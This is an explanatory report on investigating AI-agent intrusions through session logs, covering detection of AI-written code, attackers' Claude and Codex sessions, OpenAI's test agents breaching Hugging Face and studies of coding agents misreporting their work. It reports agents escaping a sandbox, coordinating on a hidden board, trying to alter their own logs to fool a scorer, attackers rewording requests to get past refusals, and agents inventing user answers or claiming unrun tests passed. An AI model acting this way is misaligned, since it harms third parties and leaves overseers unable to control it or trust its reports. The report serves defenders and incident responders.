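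Removing the comments from code affects detection less than a defender might expect. *Zero-Shot Detection of LLM-Generated Code via Approximated Task Conditioning* presents a detector that uses a model to infer what task a program was meant to solve, then measures how predictable the code is given that task. AI-written code tends to be more predictable than human-written code. The researchers measured performance as the chance that the detector ranks a random AI-written program as more AI-like than a random human-written one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

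On one set of Python exercises, the detector scored 94.2% both with and without comments. On a harder set, removing comments lowered its score from 93.8% to 90.7%. Removing them from the first set lowered the score of a simpler method, which measures predictability without guessing the task, from 75.7% to 71.0%. The detector uses comments as clues to the task but excludes them when it scores the code. Scoring the comments too made it less accurate.

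The detector caught about 84% of AI-written programs at a setting that wrongly flagged 10% of human-written ones. It performed better on longer programs, which is a disadvantage for a defender looking at short attack commands. The researchers used models from 2024 or earlier and left edited code for future work.

Another detector, *LLMSniffer* (2026), removes comments before it examines a program. Its developers consider wordy comments a superficial sign of a model's style and want the detector to learn from the code's structure instead.

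Structure can also help identify which model wrote a program. For *The Hidden DNA of LLM-Generated JavaScript*, Tihanyi, Cherif and colleagues (2025) collected 50,000 programs from 20 models and trained software to identify which model wrote each one. The software was correct 95.8% of the time when choosing among five models and 88.5% when choosing among twenty. Accuracy was still 91% after they removed comments and formatting, and 93% after they shortened variable names.

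These results don't show that software can tell AI-written code from human code, because the collection contained no human programs. An attacker might also use a model whose code wasn't in the classifier's training data, and Tihanyi and colleagues warn that the recognisable patterns can change quickly with new models. All the tests described here used ordinary programs such as exercise solutions and web services, so the error rates may differ for attack scripts.

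### Why comments make a poor alarm

Even perfect evidence that an AI wrote something would not separate attacks from ordinary work, because legitimate developers also use models. *An Exploratory Study on LLM-Generated Code and Comments in Code Repositories* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites Google's 2024 statement that models wrote 25% of its new code. Microsoft put its figure at 20% to 30% in 2025. In a 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 developers, 90% used language models at work. These proportions have probably grown since.

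Nobody knows how much of a typical company's code comes from a model, and detectors do not settle the question. Ji and colleagues ran detectors on eight active software projects and found that the share of code flagged as AI-written fell between 2021 and 2025. Developers were rapidly adopting AI during those years, so the decline probably reflects flaws in the detectors more than a change in the code. The researchers had no reliable labels to check the results against.

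Some practitioners are more confident in comments as a warning sign. *Hunting for Agentic Attack Artifacts* (Trent, 2026) calls them "high-signal" and recommends searching for tutorial-style comments near code that encrypts files, reads credentials or deletes data. Trent argues that attackers would find it hard to remove the comments without making their agents less effective.

However, the harness could keep a commented copy for the model and remove the comments just before sending the code to the victim. This can be automated, as Tihanyi and colleagues did for their whole collection. Trent's narrower search, for comments near risky operations, should produce fewer false alarms than searching for comments alone. It would still flag many legitimate scripts, since administrators also encrypt backups and delete old databases.

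A legitimate agent's actions can also look like an attacker's. Huntress's *Codex Red* describes a developer who was using Codex to build two applications on an already infected Linux computer. When the developer complained about loud fans on 19 March 2026, Codex limited the processor use of a hidden cryptocurrency miner but did not diagnose the infection. The developer installed Huntress's monitoring software the next day, and it immediately raised a series of alerts.

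Some alerts came from commands that Codex had run while troubleshooting the computer. Others came from attackers, who were installing more mining software and stealing passwords and keys. At least two groups had broken in. Huntress's analysts wrote that Codex's commands looked "remarkably similar to attacker reconnaissance", because both examined running programs and system settings. The analysts told them apart by reading Codex's session logs and the developer's chat history, then matching the timestamps. An alarm for AI activity would have led them to the developer's own assistant. Huntress reported no sign that the attackers were using AI.

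An invented example shows how harmless scripts can swamp an alarm with false alerts. Suppose a company runs 10,000 scripts a day, 10 of them malicious, and that narrated code appears in 90% of the malicious scripts and 60% of the harmless ones. An alarm triggered by narration would catch 9 of the 10 malicious scripts, but it would also flag 5,994 of the 9,990 harmless ones. Only about one alert in 667 would point to a malicious script.

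Suppose the company looks instead for a behavioural sign, such as a web application creating a container with full access to its host. This sign appears in 80% of the malicious scripts and 0.01% of the benign ones. It catches fewer attacks but produces only about one false alert a day.

| Alarm on (all figures invented) | Attacks caught per day | False alerts per day | Alerts that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
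| Narration | 9 | 5,994 | 0.15% |
| Behavioural sign | 8 | about 1 | 89% |
| Both, if independent | 7.2 | about 0.6 | 92% |

The difference comes from how much more common each sign is in malicious scripts than in benign ones. Narration is only 1.5 times as common, so finding it barely changes the odds that a script is malicious. The behavioural sign is 8,000 times as common. Every five days, requiring both signs would prevent about two false alerts at the company but miss four more attacks, which few security teams would accept.

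The combined alarm could do even worse in practice, because the two signs may not be independent. The benign scripts that trigger the behavioural alarm might come mainly from AI assistants doing administrative work, as Codex was for Huntress's customer. If all of those scripts contained narration, requiring narration would remove no false alerts. The company would still miss the extra attacks, and the share of alerts that were real would fall slightly, to about 88%.

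## Reconstructing an incident from session logs

A session log can include the operator's prompts, the output of each command and sometimes the agent's reasoning text, all of which a captured payload lacks. With the whole log, an investigator can see what a person asked for, what they left to the agent and which commands worked. The public evidence on JADEPUFFER and 3AM was not enough to answer those questions. Three investigations published between June and August 2026 used session logs.

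### Where session logs are stored

Claude Code and Codex both write session logs by default. *Lab Notes* (2026), a forensic examination of Claude Code, lists the contents of each record, including the time, the tool, the exact command, its full output and the working directory. Vaughan (2026) explains in *Codex CLI Session Forensics* that Codex saves each session as a text file with one record per line. IRFlow's *AI Query History and AI App Artifacts*, the documentation for a forensic tool, gives the log locations for several other agents.

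| Agent | Usual location of session logs |
|---|---|
| Claude Code | `.claude/projects`, plus a separate `history.jsonl` in `.claude` |
| Codex | `.codex/sessions` |
| Gemini CLI | `chats` folders under `.gemini/tmp` |
| Cursor | `agent-transcripts` folders under `.cursor/projects` |
| GitHub Copilot | `chatSessions` folders in the code editor's workspace storage |

The records of one task can be spread across many files, because an agent may start child agents to do part of the work. An investigator who copied only the latest file could miss damage done by a child agent. Apache SkyWalking's *Replay Claude Code Sessions Without Plugins or Configuration Changes* (2026) describes a tool that joins these records into a single view.

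These folders are stored on the machine that runs the agent, which in an attack is usually the attacker's own. Investigators get them when the attacker runs the agent on someone else's server or leaves the folder open to the internet. The model provider may also have a copy of the session, possibly with reasoning text that it withholds from customers, but outsiders can see that copy only if the provider cooperates. Agents also leave notes, tools and stolen files in shared storage such as code repositories and package caches. Those files rarely contain a full session record, but anyone with access to the storage can collect them.

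### One attacker's sessions

In June 2026 the malware researchers at OALABS described more than 1,000 Claude and Codex sessions from a single attacker. According to OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, the attacker had broken into a server belonging to a friend of OALABS and was using it to attack other organisations. The friend downloaded the attacker's working directory before cleaning the server. The attacker had run both agents in that directory, so it held their complete session logs, along with tools they had written and records of the breaches. OALABS had Claude write a program, ASF Triage, to help sort through the material.

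Arranging the sessions by date showed that some of them were not the attacker's. The Claude installation had belonged to a software developer, who used it for website design and other harmless projects. The logs recorded a break-in on the developer's machine on 2 February 2026 and, on 16 February, the copying of the whole installation to a server the attacker controlled. Anyone who treated the folder as one person's record would have confused the developer's work with the attacker's. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* adds that the folder contained archives of other stolen Claude installations, which suggests that the attacker stole them routinely.

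The prompts showed how little the attacker contributed. A typical instruction was as vague as "recon this", and Claude then looked for exposed services, wrote exploits and collected data. An analyst with only the exploits might have credited the attacker with Claude's skills. The attacker also presented the work as an authorised red-team exercise, in which a company agrees to a simulated attack. Across all the sessions, Claude flagged nine policy violations and Codex one, and the attacker usually got past them by rewording the request.

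For each successful breach, Claude wrote a report that included a dollar estimate of what the stolen data could earn. In one session it ranked the victims by projected value in a report titled "Goldmine". The attacker eventually obtained a list of options, including extortion, selling access and stealing funds directly. A genuine red team has no use for such a list, so the list is strong evidence that the attacker wanted money.

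OALABS found nothing in the logs to confirm that the attacker made money by selling data or stealing funds, though a sale could have taken place in a messaging app that the agents never touched. The dollar figures were only Claude's estimates. The count of at least 14 breached companies is better supported, because OALABS had tools and other files from the breaches as well as the agents' reports.

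Clues to the attacker's identity came from two unrelated requests. In one, the attacker asked Claude to edit a résumé that gave a full name, location, education and LinkedIn profile. In the other, the attacker confirmed a home IP address while checking whether someone had hacked one of their own machines. Based on these requests and other corroborating evidence, OALABS believes the attacker is a young man in Addis Ababa, Ethiopia. The résumé alone was not enough to identify the attacker, because two people had used the same installation and it could have belonged to either of them or to someone else.

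OALABS also recovered what it calls the models' "internal monologue". Given what Anthropic and OpenAI return to customers, this was probably a summary in most cases, so an investigator should not treat its wording as the model's own.

### Logs that attackers exposed by mistake

Cisco Talos, the threat-intelligence group of the networking company Cisco, studied logs from many attackers in August 2026. The logs came from machines running Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. Nick Biasini of Talos said in Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) that the attackers had exposed the logs online through their own security mistakes.

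The sample therefore over-represents careless attackers, because it leaves out anyone who secured their server, deleted the logs or used an agent that kept none. Talos reports that most attackers easily got past the models' safeguards, but it gives no total for the attackers or files it examined, so the finding can't be used to estimate a rate for attackers in general. The sample does extend beyond beginners to the operators of Hephaestus, a toolkit that could take an attack from reconnaissance to a lasting foothold without human action. Talos's individual cases are more informative than its generalisations, partly because they show which questions investigators can answer from a log.

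The records Talos recovered varied from case to case. For one French-speaking operator who stole passwords and keys from web servers, it found the operator's standing instructions to the agent but no conversations. According to the instructions, the project's purpose was to extract credentials, test them and copy the code they unlocked. Another file listed 121 kinds of command that the agent could run without asking. The instructions mentioned a source list of 90 million web addresses, and a saved checkpoint showed that the program had reached line 18,222,511. If the checkpoint refers to that list, the operator had got through about a fifth of it.

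Prompts are also unreliable evidence of what an operator intended, because operators lie to models to get their help. In one case, the operator of a bulk-email system wanted to send "account update" messages to people on lists with names such as "bigbasket", an online grocer. The model at first called this "phishing-adjacent". The operator then claimed that the recipients were former members of Tubely, an old social site. The model accepted this, described the messages as accurate, and suggested that the list names were only internal labels.

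Talos checked the story against other evidence. The operator had elsewhere described the lists as separate audiences, and in public posts from 2009 to 2011, people accused Tubely of inviting contacts from its users' address books without consent. An investigator who read only the end of the conversation would have found an AI model endorsing a claim it could not check.

The same logs contained a four-message campaign to promote a mobile game. Talos could confirm that the model had written the messages but not that anyone had sent them. In another case, an operator had hijacked other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The operator's server had recorded as many as 582 connected miners, and records from the mining service showed payments to the operator's wallet, so Talos knew the operation had made money. But the conversations in that case did not connect AI to the mining software,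 so Talos did not know whether an agent had helped build the operation.

Even a detailed log may not show whether the work was legal. Talos recovered 64 sessions from a Portuguese-speaking security tester who worked on Brazilian websites. A report in the name of a security company and the use of a test environment suggest legitimate consultancy. However, the tester acknowledged that one server did not belong to the target but later tried passwords against it. Investigators would need the contract to check whether a client had approved any of the work, and an agent would not have needed to read that contract to do the testing.

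### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They turned out to belong to OpenAI, which was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. In each exercise, an agent has to retrieve a secret string called a flag by exploiting a specified vulnerability in a target program. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could install software through a package store called Artifactory. OpenAI disclosed that the agents got online by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in Artifactory.

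Hugging Face found the intrusion before it knew who was responsible. According to a timeline the programmer Simon Willison compiled from an OpenAI conference talk, OpenAI found out after an internal investigation, when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials. It learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them because the attacker had used them.

OpenAI then invited in two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. The three published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). They spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke to nine of its researchers in some depth. They worked from about 1,300 session logs with raw reasoning text and 1.2 million entries on a message board the agents had improvised.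 OpenAI did not pay them, but it supplied model usage worth about $400,000 for the analysis.

An agent with an impossible exercise started the message board on 8 July. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30–40% of its exercises are impossible. The agent noticed that it could create folders in Artifactory's cache and that other agents could see the folders' names, so it created a folder whose name was a request for help. Roughly 1,200 agents eventually joined in, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files.

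On 10 July one of the agents found working Hugging Face credentials on the internet and posted them to the board. The next day the same agent uploaded a malicious dataset that made a Hugging Face server return its own files, and by the afternoon another agent could run code on the company's servers. About 700 agents took part in the attack. Many of them stopped abruptly at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, and the investigators could not determine why. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July.

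### Checking for missing logs and missing times

The investigators first had to check whether they had the right logs. OpenAI initially supplied about 285, which it selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Wijk and colleagues took 100 random messages from the board and tried to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. Fifteen concerned the Hugging Face attack, and the team could trace only three of those. OpenAI repeated the test with a larger sample and estimated that the logs covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity.

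For the third visit, OpenAI supplied 1,196 logs, this time found through a simple search for agents that had used the board. The investigators repeated their test and found the exact action behind 93 of 100 messages and the likely author of another six. They concluded they now had a little over 90% of the board's activity for the main week. They could run this test because the board recorded the agents' actions separately from the logs. With the first set of logs alone, they could have written a coherent account without realising how much was missing.

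The logs also lacked a time for each action. The investigators found points where an agent had seen the current time, for example by running the computer's date command, and estimated the times of the actions in between from their position in the log. To test this method, they hid some of the known times and tried to predict them. The median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, although the worst was off by about nine hours. The estimates are accurate enough to show when hundreds of agents switched to a new target, but they may not show which of two agents acted first if they acted only seconds apart.

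### Inferring motive from reasoning and messages

Most messages on the board were strings of abbreviations that made little sense without context. The investigators thought "PHASEONE" was a project stage, and learned only on their third visit that it was an agent's name. They made progress by tracing each message to the agents that had written and read it, then reading those agents' reasoning at that point.

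This changed the explanation for the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how an automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. Hugging Face and OpenAI had both described the attack as an attempt to cheat on the test, which suggests a search for the answers, but the agents had worked out how to calculate their flags within hours of starting the board. After reading the ExploitGym paper, however, they expected the scorer to read their session logs and reject any flag obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI was not running such a check. The same mistaken belief led many of the agents to look for ways to alter their own logs.

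To examine motive more systematically, the investigators had a model label the reasons given by 100 agents that joined the attack during the peak hour for joining, on the morning of 11 July. An agent could give several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
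| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment or division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The model labeled interest in the scorer as the main motive for about 60% of the agents, and interest in solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check the labels carefully, and they thought these two motives were often hard to tell apart. The figures are good evidence that interest in the scorer was widespread, but weaker evidence that it mattered more than finding solutions.

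The reasoning text also helped the investigators check whether the agents had mistaken the attack for part of the exercise. One agent wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." In a sample of 10 to 30 logs, the investigators found that agents often acknowledged that their behaviour was unintended, and found no agent that concluded the attack was part of the task. Hugging Face could not have learned this from its own server records. The investigators could not test whether the stated reasons drove the actions of the main model involved, an internal research model that OpenAI had shut down after the incident.

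### How much confidence the findings deserve

Many of the logs ran to millions of tokens, so the investigators had agents running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading. One of these agents left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of logs. The analyzing agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. When an attacking agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocuous description, the analysis did not make clear that this was deceptive.

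GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack, making up about 5% of the agents. The investigators found no case of it lying to them but doubted they would have noticed if it had. They checked samples by hand, but say they are less confident than they would be about a simpler incident that people could examine themselves.

OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, and nearly all the evidence dated from 7 July or later. The scope excluded the message boards that agents had used during training since May, the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, and the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and response. The last exclusion matters because, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June that responders traced to agents using an improvised message board. Staff on call decided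 that the evaluation did not need to stop.

That detail comes from OpenAI's own 37-page report, published the same day as the independent one, which is 91 pages long according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's report beforehand and did not check its claims. OpenAI's report drew partly on their investigation, so agreement between the two is not always independent confirmation.

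OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the independent report. It allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts of reasoning text, so the investigators paraphrased many others, and it withheld some details of how it had trained the research model. The investigators say that, except where they note otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions. They also acknowledge that in some editorial decisions they considered the risk of discouraging other companies from inviting in outsiders, but they stand by their findings.

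### What people outside OpenAI could establish

Two earlier accounts show how much of this was visible without session logs from OpenAI. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, relied on more than 17,000 recorded attacker events. *Dead Drops in Public* (2026), published on 31 July by the AI security company HiddenLayer, used only publicly accessible material. HiddenLayer found two public Hugging Face repositories where the agents had stored tools and stolen files, and retrieved 510 of the 544 items in them.

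| Question | Hugging Face, 16 July | HiddenLayer | Wijk and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| What did the attackers reach? | Internal datasets, credentials and several server clusters | Some of the stolen files and credentials | Relied partly on the two companies' accounts |
| Who were they? | A swarm of automated agents, model and owner unknown | OpenAI's agents, according to the companies' accounts | About 700 OpenAI agents |
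| How did they work together? | Not covered | Could not tell one agent from several | Through a shared message board |
| Why did they do it? | Not covered | Files fit an attempt to cheat, but cannot settle motive | Mainly to learn about the scorer |

In their outside accounts, HiddenLayer and Hugging Face could establish serious harm without an agent's narration of its own actions. HiddenLayer found a working cloud credential that anyone could have copied from the public repositories, and 55 configuration files from a single sweep of Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face could identify how the attackers got in and which credentials it had to replace.

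Hugging Face's records also provide a check on the session logs. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* gives daily figures from the company's later reconstruction, which counted about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The busiest day was 11 July, with 7,677 actions. Traffic on the agents' message board, which comes from a different company's records, peaked on the same day.

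HiddenLayer had more trouble working out what kind of attacker it was. The tools duplicated one another, with the same login process built at least three times, and the attacker had guessed filenames that a directory listing would have revealed. HiddenLayer described an actor with "immense capability but with limited memory", but noted that several copies of a model running in parallel could produce the same pattern. Based on the session logs, parallel work probably explains much of the repetition. Memory loss may also have contributed, because the agents' containers sometimes reset to an earlier state.

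The quality of the tools did not help identify the attacker either. HiddenLayer found sound encryption alongside crude scripts, all from the same day. Anthropic has similarly reported from its own investigations that sophistication is no longer a reliable sign of who is behind an operation.

The last upload HiddenLayer recorded was at 01:38 UTC on 12 July, minutes after many of the agents stopped running. The shutdown may explain why the uploads ended, but someone who could see only the repositories could just as easily have concluded that the attackers had finished or moved elsewhere.

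### An order of work

These cases suggest that responders should preserve the files before doing anything else. OALABS had its evidence because the server's owner copied the whole working directory before cleaning the machine. A good copy includes the records of any child agents and the operating system's logs. It also needs protection because SpecterOps' *Blacklight* (2026) warns that agents' folders can contain access tokens that would let someone impersonate the user's agent session. Responders should restrict access to the copy and arrange for the owners of any live credentials to revoke them.

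Security teams will probably need a model to help read the logs, and commercial models may refuse. Hugging Face's first attempts failed because the providers' safeguards blocked the attack commands in its logs. It switched to GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers, and finished the analysis in hours, when it would usually take days. It advises other organisations to choose and test such a model before an incident. Running the model locally also avoids sending stolen credentials in the logs to an outside provider.

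Investigators should start the timeline with actions. CloudSEK, a security company, dated another AI-driven operation from July 2026 by combining session logs with file modification times and command history. A forensic tool called agentdfir can compare a session log with the operating system's records. If an action appears only in the session log, investigators should mark it as unconfirmed. They should also look for an independent list they can use to check for missing sessions, as Wijk and colleagues did with the message board.

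Investigators can then link the agent's narration to the actions around it. They should keep the operator's prompts separate from the agent's text, and record whether any reasoning is raw or summarised. If several people used the same installation, they need separate evidence of who was typing in each session.

Motive belongs in a separate column, next to the evidence for it and any plausible alternative. Three entries from the Hugging Face attack could look like this:

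| Action | Narration | Inference about motive |
|---|---|---|
| On 10 July an agent finds working Hugging Face credentials and posts them to the board | It writes that it must report immediately to another agent | It was probably carrying out that agent's assignment |
| On 11 July an agent runs code on a Hugging Face server | It writes that earlier agents' hidden logs could contain new ideas and that it can help others | It probably wanted clues for its own exercise and for other agents |
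| A coordinating agent stops working on the attack after its helpers find no link to the test targets | It had asked them to look for a link, while calling one unlikely | It may have lost interest, or it may have run out of budget, since its log ends soon afterwards |

Ordinary descriptions can contain inferences about motive too. Hugging Face wrote that its analysis had separated real damage from "decoy activity", which implies the attackers were trying to mislead its staff. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents often discussed getting past automated security checks but rarely mentioned avoiding detection by people. Some of the apparent decoys may have been failed attempts, or several agents trying the same thing.

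## Checking what an agent says it did

An agent's claims about what it did are easier to check against an action log than its claims about why it did it, but the reader still has to decide which log entry, if any, each claim refers to. Most of the research covers coding agents because some developers publish the agents' complete sessions.

### Comparing the plan, the log and the report

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich made this comparison across 5,851 sessions containing 355,942 tool calls. The sessions come from *SWE-chat*, a public collection of open-source developers' sessions with coding agents.

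Prose and tool calls are too different to compare directly, so the researchers translated the plan, the log and the self-report into sequences of six action types:

- read: open or search files
- write: create or edit files
- execute: run commands, tests or builds
- network: fetch something from another computer
- orchestrate: manage task lists or child agents
- other

Fixed rules assigned a type to each tool call. A language model split the agents' plans into steps and their reports into claims, and keywords determined the type of each step and claim.

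The researchers then calculated three scores. In the formulas below, P is the plan, L is the log, R is the report, and |P| is the number of steps in the plan. LCS is the length of the longest common subsequence, meaning the longest series of steps that appears in both sequences in the same order, even with other steps in between.

| Score | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence | 1 − LCS(P, L) / \|P\| | 0 if the agent carried out the whole plan in order, 1 if it carried out none of it |
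| Omission | Logged actions that no claim refers to / all logged actions | 0 if the report covers every action, 1 if it covers none |
| Repair | LCS(R, P) / \|R\| − LCS(R, L) / \|R\| | Positive if the report is closer to the plan than to the log |

Suppose an agent plans to read the code, write a fix and execute the tests. Its log shows read, read, write, read, write, read. It reports that it fixed the code and that the tests pass, which translates to write, execute.

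The log contains the planned read and write, in that order, but not the planned execute. Two of the three planned steps match, so divergence is 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. The claim about the fix matches one of the two writes, and the claim about the tests matches nothing. The report therefore omits five of the six logged actions, for an omission score of 0.83. Both reported steps appear in the plan, but only one appears in the log, so repair is 2/2 − 1/2, or 0.5. Repair is positive because the agent reported a step that it had planned but never took.

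The researchers also measured recoverability, which is how well a reader could reconstruct the log from the report alone. They gave a model only the report, asked it to list the types of action the report implied, and compared its list with the real log. They scored the match using F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when the list is both correct and complete.

### What reports leave out

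Omission averaged 0.906, so a typical report referred to about one action in eleven. Recoverability averaged only 0.202.

These figures mostly show that reports are short. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Each claim can match only one action, even a claim like "I updated all nine configuration files". Four claims can therefore match at most four of 59 actions, so omission would be at least 0.93 however honest the report is. The median was 0.949. Recoverability has a similar limit, since a reader who correctly listed four actions would score 0.13 against a log of 59. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich acknowledge that a report covering every action would be as long as the log.

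The omission measure also weights every action equally, so leaving out a routine file search counts as much as leaving out a deletion. The logs contained 1,148 commands of kinds that are hard to reverse, such as deleting whole folders or overwriting a project's shared history. A security team would care more about how many of those commands the agents reported, which the study did not measure.

A sparse report is almost no help in deciding which sessions to inspect. Omission was only about 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed the agent's code, though the difference is statistically significant.

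### Reports that resemble the plan

Agents often departed from their plans. In the 2,646 sessions with both a plan and a log, divergence averaged 0.357, and agents abandoned 27.7% of planned steps on average. Developers were no more likely to correct the code in sessions with high divergence. This makes sense because an agent that learns something from the code may have good reason to change its plan.

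Across the 2,327 sessions in the study that had a plan, a log and a report, the median repair score was zero, so agents' reports did not generally favour the plan. But repair scores rose as agents diverged further from their plans. In a regression, the predicted score, on a scale from −1 to 1, was 0.771 higher for a fully abandoned plan than for a fully executed one. The difference was still 0.731 after the researchers adjusted for the lengths of the plan, log and report.

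Part of this relationship is built into the formulas. When an agent carries out its whole plan in order, everything the report shares with the plan also appears in the log, so repair cannot be above zero. More generally, repair cannot exceed divergence multiplied by |P|/|R|. In the worked example that limit is 0.33 × 3/2, or 0.5, which is the score the report received. Because the limit rises with divergence, repair would probably rise somewhat even if agents ignored their plans when writing reports. Adjusting for length does not fix this. The researchers could test for it by giving each session a report from a different session and recalculating the slope.

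The finding is therefore suggestive, and the data behind it are also rough. The researchers checked 171 plan steps that the model had extracted and found that the agent had not stated 33 of them. A typical report contains only about four claims, so the repair score can take only a few values.

Classifying actions into six types can also hide false claims. In one session the agent reported that all tests passed, although the only commands it had run were text searches through the test files. Text searches and test runs both count as "execute", so the report would appear to match the log if only the action types were compared. Anyone checking a particular claim needs to see the commands themselves.

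### Claims with no action behind them

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also checked by hand individual claims against the detailed logs. Four of their examples show how specific the comparison has to be.

| Claim in the report | What the log contains | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| All tests pass | File reads and text searches, but no test run | Unsupported |
| Changes pushed to the remote copy of the project | Reads, three edits and a check of local changes, but no push | Unsupported |
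| Pull request #117 created | Commands that inspect an automated test run, but none that creates a pull request (a proposal to merge changes) | Unsupported |
| Merge resolution committed | A merge, three edits, a commit and a push | Supported |

An unsupported claim may still be true. The pull request might date from an earlier session, for example, or the developer might have created it. But a reader who relied on the report would wrongly assume the agent had done or checked these things during the session.

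The study's software classed 35.3% of all claims as unsupported, but the researchers draw no conclusion from that figure. The software used simple rules to classify 45.2% of the claims, for instance by searching the log for a file named in the claim, and a language model to judge most of the rest. To test the model, the researchers judged 99 of the claims it had judged, without seeing its verdicts.

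The model agreed with the researchers on 56% of the claims, when chance alone would have produced about 45% agreement. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.185. The model's errors mostly favoured the agent, as it accepted 67% of the claims while the researchers accepted 36%. In 37 cases the model accepted a claim that the researchers rejected, and the reverse happened in only seven.

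The true share of unsupported claims is therefore probably above 35.3%, which Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich describe as a lower bound. They rejected 64% of the 99 claims they reviewed themselves, but that rate is not a better estimate, because they chose those claims to cover each kind of verdict the model gave and left out claims that the rules had settled. A security team planning to have a model compare reports with logs should first test the model on cases that people have checked, including some false claims.

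All of these results come from coding sessions, and 82.9% of the sessions used Claude Code. The researchers considered two collections of data on agents that operate ordinary computer programs, but one contained no prose from the agents and they did not process the other in time. The rates could be quite different for agents that administer servers or carry out attacks.

### How often agents mislead their users

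Another way to find false reports is to look for user complaints about them. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) used GPT-5.4 to search 20,574 coding sessions for points where a developer corrected the agent or objected to its work. They found 16,118 such episodes, and in 22.58% of them the agent misreported the status of its work. Typically, the agent said a feature worked and the developer replied that it still failed.

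The 22.58% is a share of complaints, not of sessions. It corresponds to about 3,640 episodes of misreporting, so at most 18% of sessions contained one of them, and fewer if some sessions had several. The method misses false claims that the developer didn't notice or that the developer fixed without comment. Two researchers reviewed a sample of 200 episodes and accepted 93%, so most of the episodes it finds are genuine.

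In more than a quarter of the misreporting episodes, the agent had also broken an explicit instruction. Some of these agents reported that they had met the developer's condition despite visible evidence that they had not. In 48.17% of its judgements about the cause of misreporting, the model recorded that the cause was impossible to determine.

Tang and colleagues also report that misreporting made up a growing share of complaints between February 2025 and April 2026. This is weak evidence that agents were becoming less honest about their work, because the overall rate of complaints fell during the same period and the growth was not statistically significant in either command-line or code-editor sessions alone. Misreporting made up a larger share of complaints about command-line agents (26.66%) than about agents in editors (20.36%), so the overall increase in its share may partly reflect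 the growing number of command-line sessions in the data.

Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* looked for misleading reports whether or not anyone had complained. The research group had Claude Opus 5 read 8,600 sessions and flag "overselling", in which an agent's messages would lead a reasonable user to think the work was more complete or better tested than the evidence showed. A case counted only if the agent could easily have given an accurate account, for example by writing that it had not run the tests. A second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, argued against each severe verdict and then decided whether it should stand.

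The models found severe overselling, where the deception was blatant or had serious consequences, in 1.8% of sessions. Transluce gives this figure once as a share of the *SWE-chat* sessions and once as a share of all 8,600, which also include its own staff's sessions.

In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview a user about a project and record the answers for other agents to follow. The tool for asking questions was broken and returned 16 empty answers. After each one, the agent wrote that the user had chosen an option, and it saved the invented choices as the user's decisions. When the confused user asked where the answers had come from, the agent replied, "I was effectively making up all the decisions myself". A check that looked only for calls to the question tool would have found all 16, so a reviewer also had to see that the answers were empty to know the agent had invented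 the choices.

In a milder case, an agent listed a menu link under "Verified working". The agent had written the link and put the new version of the site online, but it could not see whether the link appeared because the page was behind a login. It had good reason to expect the link to work but had not verified that it did. Transluce accepts a caveat only if it identifies the specific gap, so adding "let me know if you hit issues" would not have been enough.

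None of these studies gives the probability that a particular report is false. The 35.3% is a share of claims, the 22.58% a share of complaints, and the 1.8% a share of sessions. Transluce's figure covers only severe cases. The studies also overlap, because all three used *SWE-chat*, which supplied about 28% of Tang and colleagues' sessions.

### False claims by attackers' agents

Attackers' agents also exaggerate what they have achieved. Anthropic described one case in *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). Attackers used Claude Code against about 30 organisations and broke into a few of them. Anthropic believes the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the work, including documenting the stolen credentials and the systems it had analysed so that the attackers could plan their next stage.

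In the full report on the campaign, Anthropic wrote that Claude "frequently overstated findings and occasionally fabricated data". Claude reported obtaining credentials that did not work, and presented publicly available information as important discoveries. In its shorter, milder announcement, Anthropic said only that Claude misrepresented public information and occasionally invented credentials, and called the problem an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

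A defender who recovers an agent's report of a break-in should treat each success it lists as a lead to check. The JADEPUFFER agent, for example, made an unsupported claim that it had backed up a victim's data. If the report lists stolen passwords, the organisation should change them all immediately, since changing a fake one does little harm. It should look for successful logins in its own records before telling customers that the attacker used those passwords.

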